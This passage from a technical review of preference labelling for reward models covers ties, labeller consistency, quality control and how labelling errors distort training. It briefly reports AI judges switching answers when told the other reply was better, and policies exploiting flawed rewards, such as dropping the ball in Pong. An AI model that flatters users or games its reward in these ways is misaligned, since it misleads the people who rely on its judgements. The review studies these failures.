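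Citing this result, the researchers developed and tested their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices for people whose answers it had not seen in training, while a general-purpose AI judge predicted 59.6%. The comparison is fair because both were tested on the same choices. But the 72.8% covers only the clearest 35% of judgements, so it does not show how the model would do on the 382 slight preferences or what it would predict for the 148 pairs people found about the same.

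### Models that include ties

Instead of forcing or discarding ties, a developer can use a statistical model that predicts them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied one such model, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, to AI reward models. Write d for s(A) − s(B), the difference between the two scores. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−d)),

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(d)),

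and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. The parameter θ, which is at least 1, controls how common ties are. When θ is 1 there are no ties, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry rule. The Rao-Kupper model is another version of the threshold example, with noise from a logistic distribution in place of the normal one. The labeller declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than log θ.

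Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970 that gives the tie a weight of its own:

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + ν × exp((s(A) + s(B)) / 2)].

The last term in the denominator is the weight of a tie, and ν controls how common ties are. In this model the odds of A against B are exp(d) for any ν, so discarding ties does not change the fitted score gap.

Omitting ties therefore has different effects under the two models. Suppose the true score gap is 1 and labellers would call 27% of such pairs ties. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would learn these gaps:

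| Treatment of ties | If labellers follow Rao-Kupper (θ = 2) | If labellers follow Davidson (ν = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Record them as half A and half B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Make labellers choose, and they pick at random | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The second and third rows are the same because a random choice is, on average, half A and half B. Christiano and colleagues' treatment of ties therefore shrinks score gaps as much as coin tosses would, but it adds less noise.

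Liu and colleagues derive the bias in the third row for the Rao-Kupper model:

fitted gap = d + log{[2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−d)] / [1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−d)]}.

The added term always pulls the gap towards 0, by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2. This result depends on the assumption that people choose at random when forced to decide on a tie. If they instead pick A whenever they perceive any difference in its favour, however slight, forced choice follows the Bradley-Terry rule exactly and there is no bias. The 81% accuracy under forced choice in Hui and Berberich's study fits this second assumption better.

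Liu and colleagues correct datasets without ties by solving the equation for d during training and subtracting the bias. They tested the correction on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, using a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With θ = 5, a very small language model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% of decided comparisons against the uncorrected version according to one AI judge, and 53.7% according to another.

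These gains do not show that the correction describes human ties, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no human tie labels to test it on. With θ = 5, labellers would call two equally good outputs a tie two thirds of the time. But when the researchers asked two AI models to find ties among the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553, at most about 2% of the pairs. This fourfold difference is another example of labellers setting different thresholds.

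The treatment of ties may matter little for ranking outputs. Zhao and colleagues scored their paintings by two methods, one counting a tie as half a win for each painting and the other using Davidson's model. The rankings had a correlation of 0.995, and the two methods gave the same winner in 98.5% of pairs. Both methods used the same reference paintings with known ratings to fix the scale, and without these the average difference between the two sets of scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The methods also differ in other ways, but the result fits the calculations above, in which the treatment of ties changes the size of a gap but not its direction.

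### How dropping ties flatters an evaluation

Suppose a new model wins 30 comparisons against an old one, loses 20 and ties 50. If the developer discards the ties, the new model has a win rate of 60%. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the win rate is 55%. In general, counting ties as half-wins instead of discarding them multiplies the margin over 50% by the share of comparisons that produced a winner.

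Lee discarded ties in his main estimates of how many judgements an evaluation needs, and describes this as a best case. On Chatbot Arena, he found that ties made up 11.4% of votes for the typical pair of models and 21.1% for the typical pair within 10 points of an even split. Discarding ties therefore exaggerates the winner's lead most when two models are similar, which is also when the size of the difference is hardest to establish.

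He recalculated the margins in three ways and reported the 10th percentile, the margin that only a tenth of model pairs fall below:

| Treatment of ties | 10th-percentile margin | Judgements needed, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Count them as half-votes | 10.5 points | 300 |
| Count them all against one model | 9.3 points | 385 |

The numbers of judgements are about a quarter higher than his rule of 2.63 / δ² gives for these margins, but the proportions are the same.

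The increase from 186 to 300 exaggerates how much half-votes raise the required sample size. The rule treats every judgement as if it were as noisy as a coin toss, but a half-vote always has the same value and adds no noise. A significance test that allows for this gives the same result as one that discards ties. Ties do increase the number of pairs people have to compare. At a tie rate of 21%, collecting 186 decisive answers takes about 236 comparisons. Discarding ties therefore does little harm if the developer only wants to know which model people prefer and plans for the extra comparisons. It does more harm if the developer reports the size of the advantage.

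Counting ties as half-votes can cause errors in the opposite direction. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers declared a tie when two images seemed too similar. On their quality scale, a gap of 1 means that 75% of observers would choose the better image if forced to choose. The simulated observers stated a preference only when they perceived a difference of at least about 0.7, a threshold that varied somewhat between observers.

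Counting ties as half-votes made the confidence intervals narrower but always underestimated the gaps in quality. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, a true gap of 1 would be estimated at about 0.9. This error cancelled the benefit of the narrower intervals. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice unless the analysis includes a model of ties. Fitting such a model well takes extra data, because the developer also has to show people pairs of identical outputs to measure how often they report a tie.

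### When a certainty threshold is worth using

A threshold is most useful when wrong labels would do a lot of harm and the developer has more pairs than it needs, as when building a test set for reward models. In the worked example, a threshold of 1 produces labels that are right 82% of the time. Labellers skip most pairs, so each label takes an average of 2.7 looks at a pair. This is about half the labour of forced choice, which would need a majority vote of five people on every pair to reach the same accuracy. However, the resulting test set would contain few close pairs, so it could not be used to check whether a reward model orders them correctly.

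Skipping also makes sense when the labeller cannot judge the pair, for example because an answer is in a language they do not read. A forced choice would then record a guess or a preference based on appearance. But if labellers skip every pair that would take effort to check, the dataset will lose the long and technical answers for which careful judgement matters most. Recording the reason for each skip would help the developer distinguish the two cases.

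Leaving out close pairs is a bigger problem in training, because they become more common as the policy improves. A reward model trained only on obvious differences has little evidence about how to rank close pairs. Stiennon and colleagues avoid this problem by training on all the labels and using only the confident ones to choose between reward models. That choice could still favour a model that does well on clear pairs and poorly on close ones.

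Differences between labellers' thresholds are a particular problem in a small panel. Suppose five people judge the same 100 pairs from the worked example. Four answer only when the perceived difference is larger than 1, and the fifth always answers. The four cautious people supply about 38 labels each and the fifth supplies 100, which is about 40% of the dataset. The fifth person's labels are also the least accurate, at 69% compared with 82% for the others. If that person has unusual tastes, the reward model will learn them disproportionately.

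A confidence scale avoids part of this problem because everyone answers every pair, and the developer can set a separate threshold for each person afterwards. It also lets the developer use a strict threshold for a test set and none for training. If labellers are told to skip unclear pairs, the developer cannot recover the missing answers or find out how sure each person had to be before answering.

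## Labeller effort and consistency over time

A labeller who prefers output A today may choose output B next week. The simplest way to test whether a label reflects a stable judgement is to show the labeller the same pair twice. If their choice changes, they could be inattentive or tired, have changed their standards, or have no preference between the two outputs. The repeated pair alone can't distinguish between these causes.

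| Cause | Typical pattern | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Mistakes on obvious pairs as well as close ones | Pairs in which one output is plainly broken |
| Fatigue | More mistakes late in a session, fewer after a break | Obvious pairs spread through the session |
| Drifting standards | Answers that are steady within a week but shift over months, mostly in one direction | The same pairs, or outputs from the same two models, shown months apart |
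| No preference | Answers that change on certain pairs, however careful and rested the labeller is | Repeated pairs with a tie option |

A single consistency figure cannot separate these causes. Take a labeller who repeats their answer on 73% of pairs. They may have a firm preference on every pair but lose concentration and pick at random a share g of the time. Their expected consistency is then

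(1 + (1 − g)²) / 2,

which is 73% when g is 32%. Or they may always pay attention but have no preference on a share h of the pairs, and pick at random on those both times. Consistency is then 1 − h/2, which is 73% when h is 54%. On pairs with an obvious answer, the distracted labeller would be right only 84% of the time and the attentive one almost always.

An attentive labeller may give inconsistent answers because two outputs are close in quality, while a distracted one may do so even when one output is clearly better. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score the outputs as similar in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

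### Swapped answers that labellers did not report

People often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly replaces something they have just chosen, an effect called choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, which used pictures of faces, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same method on preference labelling.

Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. Each judged 20 pairs of short AI replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Ten of the 20 choices were followed by a new page that showed one reply by itself, described it as the participant's choice, and asked for a written reason. On four of those pages, the reply shown was the one the participant had rejected. The page did not identify the reply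 as A or B, and participants could not look back at the pair.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Wu used AI models to sort the written reasons, then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the reply they had selected | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
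| Reasons that fitted the substituted reply | 21% |
| Something too vague to trace to either reply | 35.5% |

In one case, a participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A written reason is therefore weak evidence of why someone made a choice. Asking labellers to review their recorded answers would also catch few labels that had been reversed, for example by a software bug.

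But the 91% doesn't measure how often the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the choice and nobody judged the same pair again. A person can choose for a good reason and then forget which text they chose. The participants who described their real choice while looking at the other reply evidently remembered something about their choice, and may have barely read the reply in front of them. Nine of the 39 people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of them may have noticed it and kept quiet.

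Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether a labeller silently notices that the answers were swapped, because the platform would store the same corrupted label either way. This applies only if something has swapped the answers, since an ordinary platform records the choice the labeller makes. Wu also acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both replies on screen and usually ask for no explanation.

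Other evidence also suggests that many of the original choices were weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, though close pairs, careless participants and errors in the existing labels could all have contributed. Repeating the pairs after a delay, as in the small three-day study described earlier, would test directly whether the choices were weak.

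### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many of them seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in AI labelling, especially when the questions involve values. They place answers on a spectrum according to how much information they carry:

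- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no view but answer because the task requires it. They carry no information about values.
- **Constructed preferences** are views that people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form differently another day. They carry some information.
- **Genuine preferences** stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. They carry the most, although some are still only half formed.

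A fourth category, measurement artefacts, covers answers that reflect a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a reply the person did not read.

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and asking about the same value through a different item. Reversing the order is especially important for comparisons, because a labeller who always clicks on the left-hand output will look perfectly consistent if repeated pairs keep their order and perfectly inconsistent if it is reversed.

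None of these four checks shows whether labellers understand the question as the researcher does. A labeller can pass all of them while taking "helpful" to mean only "informative", when the researcher also meant "emotionally supportive".

Both datasets in the paper consist of ratings, not comparisons. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

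These proportions describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of all ratings lack a preference. The results also would not apply directly to comparisons, because a person whose score for a greeting varies from 10 to 100 may be using the scale carelessly and could still reliably prefer one greeting to another.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

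Some of these differences may be reasonable. In a pair about reverse-engineering an app, only one version said the aim was to find weaknesses without exploiting them, which could justify a lower score. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper notes that others might disagree.

Inattention could also explain many of the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. This makes constant guessing unlikely. But a person who passes an attention check can still lose concentration later, and may do so more often on dull content such as greetings.

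### What filtering removes

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Unreliable answers may have distorted the original verdicts, or the filter may have removed people who sincerely held a different view.

The filter did not use repeated items. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

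inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of their scores.

They interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. However, prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a labeller scores mild prompts at 20 and severe ones at 80. If half of the privacy prompts are severe, and so are half of the prompts overall, both variances are 900 and the ratio is 1. This labeller would seem to be answering at random, even if they would give the same scores next month. A labeller who gave every privacy prompt an 80 without reading it would have a ratio of 0.

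People with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than people above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the ratings more permissive. Part of the difference may come from the measure itself, because someone who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Since the two groups are equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

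The origin of the 18.6% is unclear. An appendix describes simulated panels of five people, with a score of 50 separating harmful from harmless, but does not show how its results lead to that figure. Compared with the verdicts of all the raters, the verdicts on 17 prompts changed when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the inconsistent half. The changes in both cases also suggest that choosing either half of a divided group can change the result.

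So the filter may well have removed lenient people who meant what they said. It probably did not remove any one demographic group disproportionately, since age, politics, religion, education and similar traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. But people with the same background can disagree about what is harmful.

Filtering on repeated items would be fairer, because people with unusual views pass if they give the same answer twice. Even then, excluding people who are unsure can discard useful data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

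### Quality control, step by step

Organisers usually combine several methods to find unreliable labellers:

1. **Qualification test.** Applicants label a set of pairs that the organiser has already judged. Those who agree often enough are admitted.
2. **Hidden known-answer questions.** The organiser mixes pairs with an established answer into the ordinary work, and tracks how often each labeller gets them right.
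3. **Attention checks.** Some pairs contain an output so bad that anyone who reads it will reject it.
4. **Repeated items.** Labellers see some of their earlier pairs again, preferably in another session and with the order reversed.
5. **Feedback.** The organiser shows labellers where they went wrong and answers their questions.
6. **Dismissal.** The organiser removes people who keep failing, and decides whether to discard the labels they have already given.

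Ziegler and colleagues describe an early version of this system, which the contractor Scale AI ran for them in 2019. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers. They judged many examples, and the ones that several of them agreed on became hidden questions, which Scale mixed in with the real ones it gave to freelancers. Scale kept a running estimate of each freelancer's ability, varied the number of hidden questions according to how confident it was in that person, and removed those who did badly.

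The hidden questions came from the original model, so they became recognisable as the policy's outputs changed. The policy was also learning while people were still labelling, so some of a poor worker's answers could reach the reward model before Scale identified the problem. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check each batch before using it. Quality control was also expensive. On short training runs, the hidden questions and discarded labels could easily outnumber the labels the researchers used.

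A single attention check with two options misses about half of the people who guess. Broukhim and colleagues, who compared written and spoken chatbot replies, began each session by asking participants to choose between a coherent reply and a nonsensical one. Twelve of the 106 participants failed. If all 12 were guessing, about 12 other guessers probably passed by luck. With five checks, only about 3% of guessers would pass them all.

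Each labeller also needs to repeat many items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough. That is too few to judge an individual fairly on comparisons. A rule that requires 15 matching answers out of 20 would pass only 2% of people who guess, but it would fail 46% of labellers whose true consistency is 73%. With 100 repeats, a pass mark of 62 would admit about 1% of guessers and more than 99% of labellers with 73% consistency. This need not cost much. In the paper's example, five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% of the items gives each person 100 repeats and costs $250 for all five.

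Labellers can also alert researchers to problems. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Because the instructions told labellers to reject sexually explicit text, the model learned to produce only that. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They later suggested letting every labeller stop the process, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

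### When known answers reward conformity

A hidden test question works well when it has a correct answer. On a matter of taste, the "known" answer is only the test writer's opinion, and only labellers who share it pass.

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer detailed replies and 30% prefer short ones. The trusted group prefers detail. Four in ten hidden test questions pair a detailed reply with a short one, and the rest have a correct answer. All labellers choose the correct answer, or the one that fits their taste, 90% of the time. Those who prefer detail would then score 90% on the test, and those who prefer short replies would score 58%. Given enough questions, a pass mark of 75% would remove nearly all of the second group. Agreement among the remaining labellers would rise from 71% to 82%, although nobody had become more careful.

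Scale's rule of using only examples on which several trusted labellers agreed reduces this problem only if those labellers have different tastes, because they will then disagree about the contested examples and the rule will exclude them. The rule also favours easy examples, so a labeller's score on them may be a poor measure of how well that person handles close pairs.

Labellers may also learn which answers score well on the test. Explaining a factual error helps them judge better, but telling them only "we preferred the other one" teaches them to predict the organiser's choice. In the 2019 project, the hidden questions did not reveal that labellers tended to favour copied sentences. If the trusted labellers had the same tendency, favouring copied sentences would have raised a labeller's score on those questions.

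Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers for something less ambiguous than an overall preference, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary. Two people may disagree about which flaw matters most but still agree that each has found a real one, which makes careless work easier to recognise. An organiser who needs overall preferences can instead use hidden questions only for obvious errors, such as a reply that contradicts its source, and repeat items to check whether labellers are consistent on matters of taste.

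### Standards that drift

Labellers' standards can change over months as they gain experience, learn from feedback or get used to better outputs. Comparisons avoid the drift in marks out of ten described earlier, but labellers can still gradually come to care more about accuracy, for example, and less about style.

In its 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI checked whether labellers' standards changed over time by including the same kind of comparison in most batches of work. Labellers compared summaries from the same early model with summaries written by people. Because neither source was improving, a shift in preference would have shown that the labellers' standards were changing. Their preference stayed roughly constant.

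This check is easy to run but not very sensitive. Reliably detecting a change from 60% to 65% takes about 2,000 comparisons in each of the two periods. The check also misses changes in labellers' standards that do not affect the result of the contest. For example, if both sides write summaries of similar length, labellers could develop a strong preference for longer ones without changing the result. If two labellers' standards shift in opposite directions, the effects can cancel out, so a small panel needs a separate record for each person.

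Even experienced labellers can agree less when the task changes. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six in-house annotators at Google who had been judging summaries for at least six months. The annotators switched to a new interface that let them highlight words, and they had to rank the best summaries instead of picking one. Average kappa between annotators fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop, but the new task was also harder and used different documents. A developer who changes the interface halfway through a project could easily mistake such an effect for a change in the model.

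### Long sessions

Broukhim and colleagues asked each participant to judge 20 pairs of replies and looked for signs of fatigue. Participants worked faster as they went on, but their average rating did not change. Based on the published trend, the last text pair took about 43% less time than the first, and the last audio pair about 26% less. The researchers concluded that participants had become more efficient without putting in less effort, and that sessions of up to an hour are workable for both text and audio.

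A steady average rating is weak evidence of steady effort. A tired person who moves the slider at random around their usual score will keep the same average, but their ratings will be useless for choosing between replies. Comparing reliability in the first and second halves of the session would be a better test, as would attention checks near the end. The sessions were also shorter than an hour, averaging 27 minutes for text and 47 for audio. The researchers did not find the point at which quality begins to fall and leave that to future work.

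Effort can still drop sharply in some groups. In the follow-up described earlier, where participants also heard the preceding conversation, sessions lasted about 47 minutes. In the group that heard a single voice throughout, 10 of 22 people gave nearly the same score to everything, and the faster half of the group did not distinguish between the replies. In another group, which heard a different voice for each speaker, only 9% rated this way. The sessions were equally long, so length alone does not explain the difference. The monotonous voice may have bored people, or the first group may have included more careless participants by chance.

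### Pay and the use of chatbots

Paying labellers per comparison rewards speed. At $0.50 each, a labeller who takes two minutes per comparison earns $15 an hour, and one who takes 40 seconds earns $45. Unless quality checks catch rushed work, the slower labeller gives up two thirds of their potential income by taking care. An hourly wage removes this incentive but gives labellers little reason to work efficiently.

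OpenAI paid the labellers in its 2020 project by the hour, and Gooding and colleagues paid a daily rate, so that pay did not depend on how many comparisons a labeller completed. Neither team paid a comparable group per task, so their results do not show how much difference the payment method made.

Steady employment can also make labellers' feedback less reliable. All six of Gooding and colleagues' annotators wrote that the new highlighting tool was useful, but the logs showed that one had never used it. The researchers suspected that some annotators praised the tool to protect their jobs. Labellers may be equally reluctant to admit that they are tired or that the instructions make no sense, so a record of what they do is more informative than a survey.

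Labellers can also save time by asking a chatbot for the answer. This is hard to detect in pairwise work because each label is a single click, with no writing to inspect. A capable chatbot will pass most attention checks and may give consistent answers to repeated pairs. Copying from a chatbot can also make a small panel look more reliable. Suppose that any two labellers on a panel of five normally agree on 73% of pairs. If three labellers start copying the same chatbot, and it agrees with each of the other two at that same rate, average agreement rises to 81% and the chatbot's answer is always the majority answer.

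A labeller who asks a chatbot only for a second opinion may just get their own opinion back if they mention which reply they prefer. Wu also tested older AI models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, as judges of the same kind of pairs. When told that the other reply was much better and asked to reconsider, the typical model switched its answer 91.4% of the time.

Wu disabled copying and pasting in the experiment with human participants. This makes it less convenient to delegate the labelling to a chatbot, but a labeller can still photograph the screen. An organiser could also run the pairs through popular chatbots and check whether any labeller agrees with one of them far more often than the other labellers do. A close match would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove delegation, since some people may share the chatbot's taste.

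## What labelling errors do to the trained model

Reward model training gives a misclick the same weight as a considered judgement. The harm from labelling errors depends on how many there are, and even more on whether they are biased in the same direction.

### Random errors

Suppose that labellers record the wrong answer on a random fraction e of comparisons. If p is the chance that a labeller would choose output A without such errors, the share of labels that favour A is

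observed share = e + (1 − 2e) × p.

If 60% of true preferences favour A and a fraction e = 10% of labels are flipped at random, A receives 58% of the labels. The errors shrink A's lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, but A stays ahead on average as long as e is below 50%, so a reward model with enough data can still learn the right order. At e = 50% the labels are random, and above 50% the order reverses.

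The number of labels needed to detect a preference is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so for nearly equal outputs, an error rate of e multiplies that number by about 1 / (1 − 2e)². By the sample-size rule given earlier, detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 263 labels without errors, 411 with 10% errors and 1,050 with 25%.

| Error rate (e) | Labels needed for a close pair, relative to no errors | Fitted score gap if the true gap is 1 | Fitted score gap if the true gap is 3 |
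|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.28 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 25 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The last two columns show the score gap that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn. Labelling errors shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 10% of labels are wrong, the learned gap cannot exceed log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, so the model scores a disastrous answer too close to a poor one.

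Agreement rates give a rough estimate of how many extra labels are needed because of errors. Under the independence assumption used earlier, (1 − 2e)² equals kappa with chance agreement at 50%, so at 73% agreement, training needs about 2.2 times as many labels as it would if they were error-free.

A developer who knows the error rate e can fit e + (1 − 2e) × P to the labels, where P is the reward model's prediction. Christiano and colleagues did this, assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. Random answers are right half the time, so e was 5%. The correction stops the score gaps from shrinking, but it does not recover the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

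### Errors that labellers share

Suppose that on a fraction s of comparisons, labellers choose an output just because it is longer, and the longer output is worse. If they choose the better output on a fraction p of the remaining comparisons, it receives (1 − s) × p of all the labels. With p at 60% and s at 20%, its share is 48%, so most labels favour the worse output. If a random 20% of the labels had been flipped instead, the better output would still have received 56%.

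More data makes this worse. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 points, so 48% is indistinguishable from an even split. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.5 points and the wrong order looks firmly established. Close pairs reverse most easily. A 60–40 preference reverses once s passes 17%, and a 95–5 preference only once s passes 47%.

Random and shared errors also differ in what a reward model can learn from them. Most pairs get only one label, so the model has to average over many similar pairs. Accidental clicks are unrelated to the content of the outputs, so they cancel out in that average. A shared habit of choosing longer answers does not cancel out, because the model can detect length. It learns to reward longer answers, including in outputs that nobody has labelled.

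### Early evidence from games and simulated robots

Games and robot simulations have a built-in score, so early researchers could measure how much human error hurt training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic ones from a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most Atari games, training with 5,500 human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than training with the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as training with 3,300 synthetic labels.

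If random errors explained the whole difference between human and synthetic labels, half the efficiency would correspond to an error rate of about 15%, and the Atari result to about 11%. But the researchers also suggested that the difference arose partly because contractors were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which bunched the labels in a few stages of training. The human results also came from a single run per task, while the synthetic ones were averages of three or five runs.

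Human labels clearly outperformed synthetic ones on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this guidance proved useful. The task's own score included a similar bonus, but it worked less well.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained programs on nine games, using recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons. They found that their human labellers made mistakes on 5–10% of comparisons. When they added mistakes to synthetic labels, rates in this range had little effect on most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and few labels carry information about the goal, which probably makes each mistake matter more.

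Some of the human errors were systematic. The labellers tried to guide the program, as Christiano's contractors had done with Ant, but here it backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the program became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the program could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Extra human labels still improved play in Pong considerably, so shared error was probably not the only problem there.

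### Simulated labellers

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often test training methods on artificial ones. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, start from a perfect labeller that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. They then introduce one flaw at a time:

| Simulated labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
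| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, on easy and hard pairs alike |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step of the clip 90% of the weight of the step after it |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |

Only the short-sighted labeller has a consistent bias. It gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight.

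Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken labellers. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent labellers produced better results than the perfect one. Ties may have helped because a perfect labeller who must always choose gives a tiny difference the same label as a huge one.

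These results seem to conflict with those of Ibarz and colleagues, who found that a similar error rate did little harm in most games, but the training set-ups differed. Ibarz's team had expert play to learn from, chose pairs at random and corrected for errors with the same formula as Christiano's team. The B-Pref experiments used pairs on which several reward models disagreed. These pairs contained more ties than random ones, so many of them were probably close.

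In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also tried a correction for wrong labels and found only marginal gains. Their correction works in the opposite direction from the one in the two earlier studies, which they say it follows. The earlier studies replaced the prediction P with 0.9P + 0.05, which widens the fitted gaps back towards their true size. B-Pref replaced the label y with 0.9y + 0.05, which shrinks them further. For example, if the true preference is 73% and 5% of labels are wrong, the observed share is 71%. The original correction recovers 73%, while the B-Pref version gives 69%. The marginal gains are therefore not evidence against the original correction.

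The simulated labellers leave out much of what makes human labels difficult. They all have the same preferences, so they cannot represent a panel that is divided over length or tone. They also do not model fatigue or the tendency to favour an attractive but wrong answer. The benchmark lets researchers combine flaws, but the published tests did not combine them.

### A human crowd against a perfect labeller

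*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared perfect synthetic labels with those of a large crowd for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. For each pair of clips, 50 people chose the better one, declared a tie or answered "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. Training used 100 pairs in each of ten rounds.

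The policies trained on human and synthetic labels did about equally well until the last round. Training then continued without new labels, and the policies trained on synthetic labels did better. On standing, walking and running, the policies trained on human labels earned 61%, 80% and 53% of the reward earned by a policy trained on the true score. Those trained on synthetic labels earned 96%, 91% and 60%.

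Random error is unlikely to explain this gap, because a vote of 50 people removes most such error. Even if each person were right only 60% of the time on a two-way choice, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. The crowd may have shared a mistake or understood the task differently from whoever wrote the scoring formula. In one published example, a robot that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

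The problem was not visible in the labellers' agreement scores. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the human-trained policies fell behind.

Metcalf and colleagues looked more closely at the first round, in which people and the synthetic labeller judged the same pairs. They also trained policies on only the 100 pairs with the highest agreement among people, or the 100 with the lowest. The rewards below are again relative to a policy trained on the true score:

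| Task | Synthetic labels | Human labels, random pairs | Human labels, highest agreement | Human labels, lowest agreement | Human and synthetic labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 75% |
| Run | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 58% |

Human labels did better than the synthetic labeller's perfect ones at this stage, when the robot was moving almost at random. The researchers attribute this to ties, which people sometimes declared but the synthetic labeller never did. This fits the B-Pref result for the indifferent labeller.

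In Metcalf's comparison, training on high-agreement pairs was worse than training on random ones for standing and walking, and the small advantage for running was within the normal variation between training runs. Pairs on which everyone agrees may be too obvious to teach a reward model much about finer differences. Stiennon and colleagues also found that filtering their training data by confidence did not help. Metcalf's comparison is limited, though, because only 173 pairs were usable, so the high- and low-agreement sets shared 27 pairs.

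### Corrupting a reward model's training data

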